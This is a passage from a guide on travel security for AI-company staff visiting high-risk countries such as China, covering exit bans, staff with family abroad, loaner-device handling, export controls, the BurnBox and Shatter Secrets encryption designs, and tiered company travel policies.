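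Removing her access to company systems before the trip helps both her and the company. If officers tell her to open the code repository, she can truthfully say that her account doesn't allow it, though they may take some time to believe her. They can still press her for what she knows. No employer should expect someone to sit in a cell for weeks to protect a training method, so the company should plan for the possibility that she might talk, and promise not to blame her if she does.

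Foreigners are sometimes detained on security grounds. According to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026), Chinese authorities arrested Min Zin, a US citizen and expert on Myanmar, in June 2026 on accusations of endangering national security, and Washington declared him wrongfully detained in August. His work had no obvious connection with AI.

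China's new rules on exit bans have attracted more attention among technology companies. They are part of the September order from the State Council (China's cabinet), Order No. 841, which also covers invitation letters. *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026) sets out who falls under which article. Article 4 lets the authorities stop Chinese citizens from leaving on several grounds. The one relevant to AI is a violation of export-control or technology-trade rules that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The order sets no limit on how long this ban can last, while bans on the other grounds last between six months and three years.

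A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times (2026) observes that the words "may endanger" allow officials to act before any harm has occurred. Under Article 6, officials must normally give the person written reasons and tell her how to appeal, but they can withhold the notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. In that case, she might not learn of the ban until she reaches the airport.

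Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, write that the authorities may not stop a person from leaving solely because of her occupation or employer. Shortly before the exit rules took effect, China's internet regulator said they were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Outsiders can't yet check how closely practice matches these statements. The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* found no implementing rules, and Hamamoto (2026), in *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, found no reported use of the technology ground by 6 November. Hamamoto writes for a vendor of export-control software, with help from AI, so his search is only a rough indication, and officials might not announce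 bans.

Commentators disagree about what the order means for foreigners. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) reads Article 5 as letting the authorities stop foreigners on certain sanctions lists from leaving. Zhou, Song, Guan and Hamamoto all read it as a power to refuse them visas or entry. The lawyers' reading, the second one, is probably right, since several of them went through the text clause by clause and agree. But the question matters less than it seems, because the authorities already had the power to stop foreigners from leaving. CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export-control advice, points out in *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026) that Article 28 of the law in force since 2013 bars foreigners from leaving if they are suspects or defendants in a criminal case, or if another law or regulation provides for it.

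The order also affects the people a visitor meets. Song and Guan advise Chinese companies to consider whether a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology abroad. A visitor who presses a Chinese engineer for more detail over dinner may therefore get the engineer into trouble, which is a good reason to stop when the engineer changes the subject.

### Known cases

Two exit bans became public in July 2025. One applied to Chenyue Mao, a managing director at the American bank Wells Fargo who was born in Shanghai and lived in Atlanta. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Halts China Travel After Banker’s Exit Blocked* (2025) reported that the authorities barred her from leaving within weeks of her arrival and that the bank suspended travel to China. Orange Wang wrote in the South China Morning Post that Mao was a US citizen and that China's foreign ministry confirmed the ban, saying she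 was involved in a criminal case. Malay Mail (2025) reported that she had left by 17 September, after negotiations between American and Chinese officials.

The other case involved an employee of the US Patent and Trademark Office. The State Department said that China had placed him under an exit ban while he was travelling "in a personal capacity", according to Bloomberg Law's *State Department Confirms China Kept US Citizen From Leaving* (2025). He had gone to visit family. According to Washington Post sources cited by StratNews Global, he had failed to mention his US government job on his visa application. If that is correct, a researcher should answer the question about her employer with particular care, even when she would rather not name an AI company.

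China has also stopped people from an AI company based outside the country from leaving. In March 2026, Chinese officials summoned Manus co-founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to Beijing, questioned them about possible violations of investment rules in the company's sale to Meta, and then told them they couldn't leave China, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Both men were based in Singapore. The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* adds that they could still travel within China.

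Manus is the closest of these cases to that of a visiting AI researcher, but the similarity is limited. The company started in Beijing and moved to Singapore in 2025, and the dispute was about a $2 billion sale that China later blocked. An engineer from San Francisco who comes to present a poster has no such dispute with the Chinese government. Still, the founders went to what was presented as a meeting. If a regulator summons an employee while her company is in a legal or commercial conflict with the state, she should talk to a lawyer before she travels.

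Fortune (2026) writes that Beijing routinely bars people from leaving the country when it may be investigating them, and Newsday notes that this extends to business disputes. Neither gives a number. Families and employers often have reasons to negotiate quietly, so there are more cases than the published ones. A company that sends staff to China can't calculate the risk from published cases, but it can decide in advance who would find a local lawyer, speak to the consulate and look after the traveller's family if she had to stay for several months. It should also keep paying her during that time.

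### Staff with family or citizenship in the country

The same trip can carry different risks for two colleagues, depending on their citizenship. A researcher who lives in California on a Chinese passport is a Chinese citizen when she visits Shanghai, so Article 4 applies to her, and the American consulate generally can't help her. If she has become an American citizen, her position is better but may still be complicated. Song and Guan explain that China doesn't recognise dual nationality, and that a citizen who has settled abroad and voluntarily takes another nationality automatically loses the Chinese one. But if she never cancelled her Chinese household registration, she may have contradictory records, and the new rules give officials more ways to notice. China also regards people from Taiwan as its citizens, and Taiwan's government has warned them to take extra care.

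Relatives can be a means of pressure too. In China, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need permission to travel abroad, even for short trips, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Asia Times describes earlier pilot measures that required rare-earth industry employees in key posts to report their children's plans to study abroad. These measures apply to people who work for Chinese companies. They show that the state sees family as a way to retain engineers, but they are not evidence that it has used parents in China to get secrets from someone at a foreign AI company.

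An employer should nevertheless be ready for it. If officials visit a researcher's father and ask him what his daughter does, he may be frightened, and she may not want to mention it at work. She needs someone at the company she can tell in confidence. CPNI says that nationals of countries with weaker legal protections may be more vulnerable when they travel, and that managers have a duty of care where staff may face duress.

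Treating staff with family in the country concerned as likelier to betray the company is unfair, because they didn't choose where they were born or where their parents live, and nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. It is also a poor way to predict who will pass on secrets. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 200 of them with family in that country. If one in 1,000 of the others would pass on secrets, and pressure makes this three times as likely for the 200, then on average 0.6 of the 200 would do it and 0.8 of the remaining 800. Suspecting people by origin would wrongly implicate more than 199 of the 200 on average and miss over half of the expected cases.

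These numbers are invented, and the tripled rate deliberately favors the case for suspicion. An enormous difference would change the result, but nobody has published evidence of one. A person's behavior is much more informative, for instance whether she conceals a payment or tries to open files her work doesn't require. The engineer in the Xu case had family in China, and he helped the FBI catch the officer who had approached him.

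An employer's suspicion also makes staff more exposed to pressure. A researcher who expects to lose her project if she mentions the visit to her father will say nothing, and then the officials know something about her that her employer doesn't. It is better to ask every traveller the same questions about citizenship, relatives and earlier trouble with the authorities, as far as employment law allows, and to offer help based on the answers.

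The help has to cover private trips too. The patent office employee was visiting family, and staff with relatives abroad will make many such trips without going through a travel department. A company can't reasonably forbid someone to see her parents, but it can give her the same briefing and emergency number as for a business trip, and offer to store her work phone while she is away and lend her another.

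## Clean and loaner devices from issue to return

A clean device is a phone or laptop that holds only the data and accounts needed for one trip. A loaner device is one the employer lends for a trip and takes back afterwards. Most loaners are also clean, but one that nobody wiped after its last trip isn't. A traveller can make her usual laptop fairly clean by removing nearly everything from it.

Central Washington University tells staff going to high-risk countries to assume that "any and all information on your devices will be compromised". A clean device limits the harm if that happens, because it holds little information. Whether this works depends mostly on routine tasks the IT department does before the traveller leaves and after she returns.

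### Who has to take a loaner

The main American government guidance is the Federal Mobility Group's *International Travel Guidance for Government Mobile Devices* (February 2022), which covers the phones, tablets and laptops that agencies issue to their staff. Its best practices are optional, so each agency decides whether its travellers must take a loaner. The group is part of the council of federal chief information officers, whose website still listed the guidance as the group's newest publication on mobile devices in November 2025. Phones and border rules have changed a good deal since 2022, so an employer can't rely on it alone.

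Few of the organisations that publish their rules strictly require staff to travel with a loaner. Texas A&M University's *Traveling with Technology* requires one for designated high-risk countries. Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory in California, comes close. It bans government-owned devices in countries on a Department of Energy list, even for staff who are on holiday or only changing planes there, unless they get an exception. The lab lends laptops on request but doesn't explain whether the ban covers them. It reports that foreign governments have become more likely to track or seize its devices, but gives no figures.

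The University of Bath and Central Washington University advise using a loaner device but don't require it. The University of Oregon's *Information Security recommendations before, while, and after returning from traveling abroad* does the same.

| Organisation | Loaner | Usual work device | On return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab | Available on request | Banned in listed countries, with exceptions | No steps listed |
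| University of Oregon | Advised | Allowed after cleaning | IT checks and wipes it, then restores the old profile |
| University of Bath | Advised | Allowed with as little data as possible | Scan, and sometimes a full wipe |
| Central Washington University | Advised | Allowed after cleaning | Wipe or restore before joining any network |

Universities probably advise staff to take loaners rather than require it because many have too few laptops to lend. The checklists in the NSF SECURE Center's *Travel Resource Guide* (2026), which the US National Science Foundation funded, are meant mainly for institutions with no loaner programme. An AI company with a few dozen researchers who can access weights or training code has less excuse for leaving the choice to staff. If loaners are optional, the busiest people will skip them, including some of those with the most access.

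Organisations also disagree about which trips require precautions. Utah State University tells staff to request a loaner for medium-risk destinations as well as high-risk ones. The NSF SECURE Center applies its stricter checklist to anyone who works on critical and emerging technologies, whatever the destination. The US government counts AI among these technologies, so an AI researcher would follow the same checklist for a trip to Toronto as for one to Shanghai. That seems excessive for most trips to Toronto, although the hotel Wi-Fi attacks of 2026 reached guests in several American cities.

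### Preparing a laptop and phone for Shanghai

Suppose a researcher at an AI company in San Francisco agrees to give a talk during a four-day trip to Shanghai. She needs to request loaner devices early. The University of Bath, for example, asks for at least three weeks' notice and lends from its pool on a first-come, first-served basis. If twenty colleagues are going to the same conference, her company's pool may be empty by the time she asks, which would tempt her to take her usual laptop.

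The IT department picks an ordinary business laptop whose start-up PIN resists attack well, and a recent phone that still gets security updates. A Chromebook would store less and is quick to reset, but it depends on Google's services, which China blocks. The University of Bath wants staff to buy devices and accessories before departure, while the American supercomputing centre NCSA (2019) suggested that travellers consider buying a phone at their destination. Nobody could tamper in advance with a phone she picked off a shop shelf, but her company couldn't put its own controls on it before she used it, and she would have to register a Chinese SIM card with her passport.

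Next, the department wipes both devices and reinstalls the operating system from a trusted copy. Deleting files from a used laptop is quicker but less reliable, because names and fragments survive in lists of recent files, search indexes and cached mail. Before handing over the laptop, the department records which programs, accounts and security certificates are on it. This takes a few minutes and lets the department check for changes when the laptop comes back.

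She needs very few files. The company should check her slides and export them as a PDF, because a presentation file can contain speaker notes, hidden slides and reviewers' comments. A chart pasted from a spreadsheet can also embed the whole spreadsheet, including the results she left out of the chart.

The traveller logs in with a temporary account that can't reach code or weights, much as the Government of South Australia suggests for high-risk trips. For high-profile travellers, the University of Bath also recommends using a password they have never used before and having a trusted colleague at home forward only harmless messages. The phone needs a new Apple or Google account too. The department also gives her a new hardware key.

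The Australian Signals Directorate's *Enterprise mobility* (2026) has a useful list of settings, written for government systems. The employer puts phones in a supervised mode, which lets it control the settings, and blocks data transfer over USB. It can also locate and erase the phones remotely. Users can't install unapproved apps or turn off security features. Phones also have an always-on VPN, which needs a tested alternative in China. The University of Bath adds Apple's Lockdown Mode, which turns off features that advanced spyware often exploits, such as most types of message attachment. Some websites also stop working in this mode.

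The published instructions differ on encryption. Bath lends encrypted laptops, while NCSA lent unencrypted ones with no data on them. An unencrypted laptop avoids trouble in countries that restrict encryption, but even if the drive starts empty, it may hold a session token and copies of the traveler's mail as soon as she logs in. Encryption is the better choice wherever it is legal.

The handover should take about half an hour. The traveller connects the laptop to a projector, opens her slides, and logs in from outside the office network to check that everything works. Central Washington University suggests that travellers also learn to start their devices in safe mode, so that IT staff can help them remotely. She gets the number of someone to call if the VPN fails, and a short letter stating that her employer issues such devices for travel.

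| | Goes to Shanghai | Stays in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Slides as a PDF, her published papers, a browser, the VPN program | Code, unpublished results, mail archive, team chat, file-synchronising programs |
| Phone | A new number, a dozen contacts, one messaging app, maps, translation, a payment app | Her own phone with its photos and message history |
| Accounts | Temporary mail and calendar, a new phone account | Usual company login, personal mail, main password vault |
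| Bag | New hardware key, charger, projector adapter, emergency numbers on paper | Usual hardware key, USB sticks, work notebook |

The traveler's paper notebook is easy to forget because no IT department manages it, and it may contain more algorithmic secrets than everything else in her bag.

### Four days of use

In Shanghai, she keeps both devices with her when possible and switches them off when she has to leave them behind. Central Washington University recommends turning devices fully off and on every day, which also removes malware that exists only in memory.

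The University of Oregon tells travellers not to accept any patches or updates abroad, while the Australian Signals Directorate advises installing security updates as soon as they appear. Oregon's rule protects against the fake updates that hackers have offered hotel guests, and a traveller on a four-day trip loses little by waiting to update. During a two-month stay, unpatched flaws would become the bigger danger, so the company would have to deliver updates itself through its VPN.

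If the organiser wants a researcher's slides on a USB stick, she can email them instead or give the organiser a stick to keep. Her host may also send a car. Since March 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate has told staff not to connect phones to the entertainment systems of internet-connected cars, which can collect data from the phone. It also advises against sensitive conversations in or near such cars, because they may record sound. Both precautions are easy to follow. A call to her team about a failed training run, for example, can wait until she is away from the car.

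She should write down which services she logs in to, as Oregon advises, and any period when the devices were out of her sight. The NSF SECURE Center treats an invitation to a meeting where visitors can't bring their devices as something to report. Such rules can be innocent, and AI companies have them too, but a record of when she was without the laptop will help the people who later examine it.

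### Day five

She leaves Shanghai on Thursday evening and lands in San Francisco on Thursday afternoon, having crossed the date line. If American border officers search the laptop, they find her slides. An engineer disables the temporary account when the plane lands, without waiting for anyone to inspect the devices. Disabling the account also ends its open sessions. She keeps both devices switched off overnight.

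On Friday, day five, she hands the devices in. The most important rule at this point is that they don't join the company's network. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Mobile devices and business travellers* advises scanning devices before connecting them to networks at home or at work. Central Washington University's rule is to wipe or restore them before they connect to any network. The stricter rule is better for a company with model weights to protect, but wiping also destroys evidence. If anything odd happened on the trip, specialists should copy the drive before wiping it, using a computer with no connection to anything else.

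The next job is to reset every credential she used. The University of Oregon tells staff to do this from a trusted computer, because malware on the travel laptop would capture the new passwords. The temporary account is already gone, so only the PINs and the logins for other services on her list remain, such as the conference website or an airline account. The Australian Signals Directorate's travel advice also tells organisations to retire any security token that left the traveller's possession. The company can watch her normal account for failed logins over the following weeks, in case someone learned enough in Shanghai to try logging in.

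If the traveler made notes on the laptop, someone has to retrieve them. The University of Oregon backs up the files from the trip, wipes the device, reloads the profile it saved before departure, and then copies over individual documents. Restoring the old profile is sound because nobody abroad had access to it. The copied documents could contain malware, so the IT department should scan them and, if possible, convert them to plain text or images.

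### What an inspection can find

An examiner can find a new program, an extra administrator account, a root certificate that the company didn't install, or changed start-up settings. This is easier on a clean laptop with, say, eight programs and a written record of them, because a ninth stands out. One more unfamiliar program means little on a laptop that someone has used for three years. Phones are harder to examine because their makers restrict access to the system, so specialists often depend on logs and traces of known spyware.

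An examiner may not detect that a drive was copied or that malware ran and then deleted itself. He may also miss new malware, because antivirus programs mostly recognise kinds seen before. Even after opening the case, he may miss altered firmware (the built-in software that runs beneath the operating system) or a small added component. The company may learn more from its server logs than from the laptop, for example that someone used the traveller's login from another address while she was on stage.

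The NSF SECURE Center lists signs of a compromised phone, including fast battery drain, overheating, and clicks or humming during calls. These are reasonable grounds for calling the IT department but weak evidence by themselves. Roaming and heavy use of maps also drain the battery, and an operator can intercept a call without causing noise on the line. A phone can also be compromised without showing any of these signs.

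Wiping the laptop and reinstalling its system from the company's own copy removes ordinary malware but not anything hidden in the hardware, and it may not remove malware in the firmware. If the hardware or firmware is seriously in doubt, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends wiping the device and using it only where it puts neither sensitive data nor people of lasting interest to an adversary at risk. It could run a display in the lobby but shouldn't go to another researcher. Because of the cost, the directorate advises against discarding devices lightly.

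### How clean devices fail

The most common failure is probably that travellers bring a personal phone along with the loaner. Berkeley Lab's ban covers only government-owned devices, so a scientist could obey it and still carry years of work email on her own phone. The University of Bath tells staff to remove Outlook, Teams and OneDrive from personal devices before they travel. The Victorian Government in Australia goes further and advises travellers to leave personal electronics at home and buy a disposable phone.

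Central Washington University tells travellers not to open personal accounts, such as bank accounts, on a clean device. That is hard to follow in Shanghai, where people use phones to pay for lunch and call taxis. The rule is sensible for security, but a traveller who follows it may bring her own phone to use her bank account. A company can avoid this by loading a payment app and a card with a low limit onto the loaner. The University of Bath offers some high-profile travellers temporary card numbers. The traveller may also want to call her children, so the company should set up a way to do that before she leaves.

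A traveller can undo all the preparation in a few minutes by signing in to the loaner phone with her own Apple or Google account, which may download her contacts, photos, messages and saved passwords. A browser can also download passwords and history, and a file-synchronising program such as Box Drive can download whole folders. Utah State University therefore tells staff to uninstall Box Drive, and Berkeley Lab tells them to log out of password managers and clear passwords from the browser. Some password managers have a travel mode, which removes every vault from the device except those the owner has marked as safe.

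A researcher at an AI company who logs in to her usual AI assistant on a loaner device gives that device access to months of conversations about her work, and perhaps to her mail and code through the assistant's connections. She can instead use a new account with no history or connections. The Australian Signals Directorate has a related rule, updated in June 2026, against giving unapproved AI agents access to private devices that staff use for sensitive government work.

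A loaner can also be so restricted that people work around it. If the laptop won't open the organiser's video file, the traveller will open it on another device. In Business Travel News, Stevan Bernard, an adviser at the travel-security company International SOS, says "you can give up email for a few days" and suggests leaving the laptop at home if possible. He is probably right for a four-day trip to give a talk, since a colleague can read her mail. But if she is negotiating a contract or managing a team, she needs email, and if the company doesn't provide it, she will use her personal account for company documents. The company should have her use the loaner for one full working day before the trip to see what she misses.

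An officer may reasonably ask why a phone has no photographs and only twelve contacts. The NSF SECURE Center describes the case of Chengxuan Han, a Chinese doctoral student arrested at Detroit's airport on charges of smuggling biological materials and making false statements. She had erased her phone three days before she arrived. She wasn't charged for erasing it, but the case suggests that officers may view an empty phone with suspicion. A researcher with a company loaner can truthfully explain why it is empty, and the letter supports that explanation. The researcher shouldn't fill the phone with invented contacts and photographs, because that could lead to lying to officers about them.

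### Export controls and local encryption rules

Taking a laptop to Shanghai is an export under US law, even if the traveller brings it back a few days later. The NSF SECURE Center asks institutions to check whether the items travellers take could qualify as a temporary export. The US Export Administration Regulations have an exception for ordinary work tools, which usually covers a standard laptop if the traveller brings it back within a year and keeps it under her "effective control". A laptop in a hotel safe counts as under her control, but security advisers tell her not to trust the safe, so she can satisfy the export rules and still leave the laptop open to tampering.

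Export law also covers technology stored on the laptop. Published papers don't need a licence, but unpublished technical files might, and it takes a specialist to decide which ones do. Leaving the files at home is much easier. Opening them in Shanghai through a remote connection may also count as an export, so an empty drive may not be enough if her account can still reach controlled files.

The University of Bath warns that some countries restrict encrypted devices at the border. China's Cryptography Law, in force since 2020, exempts encryption in mass-market consumer goods from import licensing, so an off-the-shelf laptop or phone is unlikely to need a permit. A specialised encryption device might need one, so a company should ask a local lawyer before sending it.

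The NSF SECURE Center advises travellers to use their institution's own VPN in countries that restrict commercial ones, but an institution's VPN isn't automatically legal in China. The University of Bath wrote in 2025 that China had never prosecuted a foreigner for using a VPN but had prosecuted returning Chinese expatriates. If that is correct, a traveller with a Chinese passport could face a greater risk than a foreign colleague carrying an identical laptop.

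### BurnBox

Some travellers can't leave their data at home, for example if they are moving abroad for a year or will work somewhere with no reliable connection. A laptop's encryption protects the data only until an officer makes the owner unlock it. In 2018 two groups of computer scientists published designs for encrypting data so that a traveller carrying it cannot open it at the border, even if she gives up every password she knows.

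*BurnBox* (Tyagi, Mughees and colleagues, 2018) describes a method called self-revocable encryption. BurnBox encrypts each file with its own random key and stores the encrypted file with a cloud service such as Dropbox. The traveller's laptop keeps an index of file names and keys. The index also has a sealed copy of each name and key, which only a separate restoration key can open. The traveller leaves the restoration key at home, at the office or with a friend.

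Shortly before the border, the traveler selects the sensitive files and revokes them. BurnBox erases their names and keys from the laptop but leaves the encrypted copies. An officer can then unlock the laptop and read everything else on it, but neither of them can open the revoked files. When she has the restoration key again, BurnBox uses it to decrypt the copies and restore the files. The index keeps entries of the same size for files she has permanently deleted, so the officer can't tell whether a missing file is gone for good.

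The prototype is fast enough for practical use. It revokes files in under 0.03 seconds, even with about 10,000 in storage. Restoring takes about a millisecond per file, or under two minutes for 100,000 files.

Tyagi and colleagues assume that the searcher can learn the traveler's passwords, copy her laptop, and see every version of every encrypted file she has uploaded. They also assume that he can't get the restoration key or alter the files in the cloud, that she has a few minutes' warning and turns the laptop off before he takes it, and that he leaves no malware that survives the search. The last assumption is weak for trips where the host state may want to tamper with the laptop, since malware could read the files as soon as she restores them. In that case, the designers say, she must never use the laptop with those files again.

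The laptop may also give her away, because Windows and other programs keep lists of recent files, search indexes and screenshots that BurnBox doesn't control. An officer can see the combined number of deleted and revoked files, but not how many there are of each. If a state watches the cloud service and sees her open a supposedly deleted file a week later, it learns that she only revoked it.

An AI company can get much the same protection as BurnBox offers by keeping the files on its own servers and removing the traveler's access for the trip. BurnBox would add most for someone who doesn't trust her storage provider, such as a journalist whose provider might cooperate with the state searching her. It is also awkward for files the traveler needs in Shanghai, because the restoration key is in San Francisco. Officers can make her ask for the key if a colleague is able to send it.

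### Shatter Secrets

In *Shatter Secrets*, Atwater and Goldberg describe a way to store a laptop's encryption key with friends at the traveller's destination. Before the trip, an app on her phone splits the key into shares, sends them to the friends, and then erases the key. To recover it, she has to meet a certain number of these friends in person.

The split uses a scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose she has three friends and wants any two of them to be able to recover the key. The app treats the key as a number and draws a random line that crosses the vertical axis at that number. Each friend gets one point on the line. Two points determine the line, and so the key, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one friend alone learns nothing. (The real calculation uses a finite set of numbers, in which one point leaves every possible key equally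 likely.) Needing only two friends also makes recovery more likely. If each friend has a 90% chance of being available, independently of the others, she has a 97% chance of recovering the key, compared with 73% if she needs all three.

The app also encrypts every share with a second key that stays on her phone, so the friends can't recover the laptop's key without her. They return the shares by touching their phones to hers. Atwater and Goldberg chose this short-range connection so that an officer can't impersonate her and ask for the shares over the phone or the internet.

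The design assumes that officers may copy both her devices but will let her continue her journey, and that they won't later obtain enough of her friends' phones. Its inventors hope the friends' rights as citizens would protect them from being forced to help. That protection is more plausible in Toronto than in Shanghai, where the police could summon two local colleagues on the same afternoon. An employer shouldn't ask someone who lives in Shanghai to take that risk for its files. As with BurnBox, malware that officers leave behind could capture the key when she recovers it.

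In the University of Waterloo's *App will protect confidential data when crossing borders*, Goldberg says travellers shouldn't have to lie, so "when you say you cannot get your data, it is true". Even if it is true, the officer can still keep the laptop or send a visa holder home. Atwater told FutureFive Australia that the app was for people such as journalists and activists who would rather face questioning than give up their data. They have chosen that risk for themselves, but an employee might accept it because her manager asked her to.

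Refusing to unlock a device can also be a crime in some places, including Hong Kong and Britain, and a court might not excuse someone who deliberately made herself unable to comply. An officer may ask a BurnBox user whether she has hidden or deleted anything. Her files stay protected whether she lies or admits it, but because lying to officers is risky, she would have to admit it or decline to answer.

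Neither system appears to be in regular use. OODA Loop reported in 2018 that BurnBox was not commercially available, and it does not appear to have become a product since, although its code is public. Shatter Secrets is an open-source Android prototype. The Canadian non-profit Open Privacy adopted it in September 2018 and hoped to study it with journalists and activists in Iran, Venezuela and Zimbabwe, but had found no funding as of 2019.

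## Company rules on who may travel where

A company also has to decide which staff may travel where, because clean devices don't protect what a researcher knows or ensure that she can return home. A travel policy sets out how the company decides and what it expects of travellers before, during and after the trip.

### From the request to the debrief

Under most policies, a researcher who wants to speak at a conference in Shanghai must first give notice. Queen Mary University of London's *Travelling to a High Risk Country* calls for at least ten working days' notice from some staff, which gives the IT department time to prepare a loan device. That is little time if the company also has to decide whether she should go at all, and perhaps ask an export-control lawyer about her slides. It is better to ask her to raise the trip before she submits a paper, so that a refusal doesn't force her to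 give up a talk the conference has already accepted.

The company then decides whether the trip needs approval. The traveler's manager is a poor choice to approve it alone, because he may want the conference talk to go ahead. The security team has the opposite bias, since people will blame it for a theft but not for a missed conference. A company can ask both and let a senior person settle disagreements. It also needs a deadline for the answer, because if nobody replies before the flights sell out, the company has in effect refused the trip without giving a reason.

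The next step is a briefing, for which the NSF SECURE Center gives universities an outline. The outline concentrates on cyber security, with shorter parts on export controls and personal safety. It advises travellers never to carry packages or samples for other people, and to ask their institution before making any agreement, even a spoken one. It also warns them about giving technical advice on lab tours. For example, if an AI researcher's hosts show her a training run that keeps failing, explaining the cause to them may count as an export.

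During the trip, the company reduces the traveler's access to its systems and expects her to check in, perhaps with a message every evening. It has to decide beforehand what to do if she misses one. Most missed messages will be due to flat batteries or long dinners, so the first steps should be ones she won't mind, such as a call to her hotel or to a colleague at the conference. If nobody has reached her by the next morning, someone should call the local lawyer and her consulate. Hourly check-ins would work less well than daily ones, because she would soon forget some and the person at home would stop worrying about missed messages.

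The debrief can be a fifteen-minute conversation within a few days of the traveler's return. Besides catching problems, it gives the company figures that nobody publishes. After a few hundred debriefs, the company will know in which countries officers searched its staff or someone asked them odd questions, and how often each happened. It can then correct its list of destinations, which had been based mostly on government advice.

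### Sorting trips by traveller and destination

The NSF SECURE Center's stricter checklist applies to any traveller who works on critical and emerging technologies or is going to a "foreign country of concern" (a US government term that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea).

This works reasonably well at a university, where a historian travelling to Rome would answer no to both questions. At an AI company, nearly every engineer would answer yes to the first question, so it would hardly distinguish one from another. Suppose a company's staff make 3,000 trips abroad a year, 150 of them to listed countries, and technical staff account for 60% of trips to both listed and unlisted countries. If a yes to either question triggered the stricter rules, they would apply to 1,860 trips, or 62%. If the first question instead asked whether the traveller has access to model weights or knows unpublished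 training methods, and the answer was yes for 10% of trips to both groups of countries, the total would fall to 435. Only 15 trips would get a yes to both questions.

These numbers are invented, but the differences matter for the people who have to do the reviews. A security team can discuss 15 trips a year at length and handle 435 with a short form. With 1,860 it will probably approve everything without reading it. But reviewing only the 15 would overlook an accountant who takes the company's payroll to Moscow. A company can avoid both problems by grading its rules, for example like this:

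| What the traveller can reach or knows | Ordinary destination | High-risk jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly public material | Usual laptop, no approval | Clean device, short briefing |
| Internal email, code or plans | Usual laptop, no approval | Clean device, manager's approval, briefing |
| Weights or unpublished training methods | Notice, reduced access | Clean device, security review, no access to code or weights, daily check-ins |

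An employee's travel category should depend on her recent work as well as her current permissions. An engineer who left the team training the next model a month ago may no longer have access to anything sensitive, but she still remembers the full training method. Any cutoff for "recent" is a guess. A year seems reasonable because companies replace their best models so often, though a list of failed experiments may stay useful for longer.

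Queen Mary University of London sorts its staff differently, by job and by where they live. Its list of high-risk countries matches the University of Exeter's, and UK-based staff may not take their usual managed device to any of those countries.

| Staff | Device | Before using it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services staff based in the UK | Loan device | Complete a security training module | Return it; IT wipes it |
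| Academics based in the UK | University-owned device they manage themselves | Confirm that they accept the guidelines | Return it after each trip or at least once a year; IT wipes it |
| Staff who live in a high-risk country | University-owned device they manage themselves | Confirm that they accept the guidelines | No wipe listed |

The university treats unpublished research as sensitive, and academics presumably hold most of it. But academics get a less controlled device than administrators, and they only have to confirm that they accept some guidelines, while administrators have to take a course. The university says teaching in these countries requires flexible equipment, and its security team occasionally audits the academics' devices. An AI company that copied this arrangement would have the least control over the laptops of the staff who hold its most sensitive information.

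The third category is still useful, because rules for visitors don't suit an employee who lives in Beijing. She can't hand in her laptop after each trip or avoid sensitive calls for a year. A company with staff based in a high-risk jurisdiction has to permanently limit what they can access.

### What AI companies have made public

None of the large Western AI companies seems to have published a rule on whether staff may travel to China or which devices they may take. Most of what they have made public is in job advertisements.

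OpenAI's job advertisements are the most informative. *Travel Security Manager*, for a post in Singapore, describes a travel security programme with "high-risk travel reviews", briefings, monitoring during trips and lessons drawn from incidents. The manager advises the company's leaders on travel decisions and maintains "decision triggers", presumably events that lead the company to change or stop a trip. Experience in East Asia is an advantage. An earlier advertisement for a job in London, *Corporate Security, International Travel and Event Security Manager*, mentioned a global programme for high-risk travel and plans to expand it. OpenAI therefore reviews some trips individually, but neither advertisement names the countries it considers high-risk or explains who can refuse a trip.

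Anthropic's *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead* describes a security team whose work includes travel and events. The person hired under *Event Security Program Coordinator* would brief staff before events and assess threats, including industrial espionage and the risk profiles of attendees. This suggests that Anthropic considers who is going as well as where. In *Security Engineer, Corporate Security* (2026), Anthropic describes limiting what each managed device can reach and prefers candidates who have protected people and devices in "higher-risk settings such as international travel". This preference, stated in a job advertisement, is weak evidence of what Anthropic's researchers carry when they travel to Shanghai.

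Anthropic's report on its AI Safety Level 3 standard, a set of stricter protections for more capable models, lists security measures under headings that include access controls, lifecycle security and monitoring. None of the headings mentions travel, but a travel rule could easily come under access controls.

There seems to be no public account of the rules at Google DeepMind or Meta. These companies have a good reason to keep such rules private, since publishing which staff may not go to China would help a foreign intelligence service work out whom to look for at conferences elsewhere.

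AI companies' staff rules sometimes become public. EMARKETER's *Immigration policy enters the workplace*, which relays a Business Insider report, describes an OpenAI programme for employees who face immigration detention or long inspections at the US border. They can get quick access to an immigration lawyer and up to $15,000 for legal fees, travel, meals and lodging. OpenAI evidently considers the journey home part of the travel risk for some of its staff.

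### Comparable rules at other employers

Travel rules in other industries are better documented. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported on an internal memo at BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. According to DealStreetAsia's *BlackRock bars employees from using company devices for China travel*, staff on business trips to China had to use loaner phones and could not take company laptops, iPhones or iPads. They also could not connect to the company through a VPN. Reuters could not verify the memo, but a source told the agency that the policy wasn't new.

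BlackRock's rule is easy to remember and covers live access as well as stored data, but it leaves a visitor with little to work on except a phone. That may be tolerable for an investment manager visiting Shanghai for meetings, but a researcher who has to present slides needs at least a clean laptop.

Consultancies have had similar rules. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that Deloitte and KPMG had told some staff to use burner phones, which are cheap temporary phones, in Hong Kong. In April 2025 the same newspaper reported that the European Commission was giving burner phones and basic laptops to some officials going to the United States. The Commission confirmed that it had updated its travel advice but denied giving written instructions to use burner phones. If even part of the report is right, the Commission apparently took precautions for travel to the United States that American employers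 take for travel to China.

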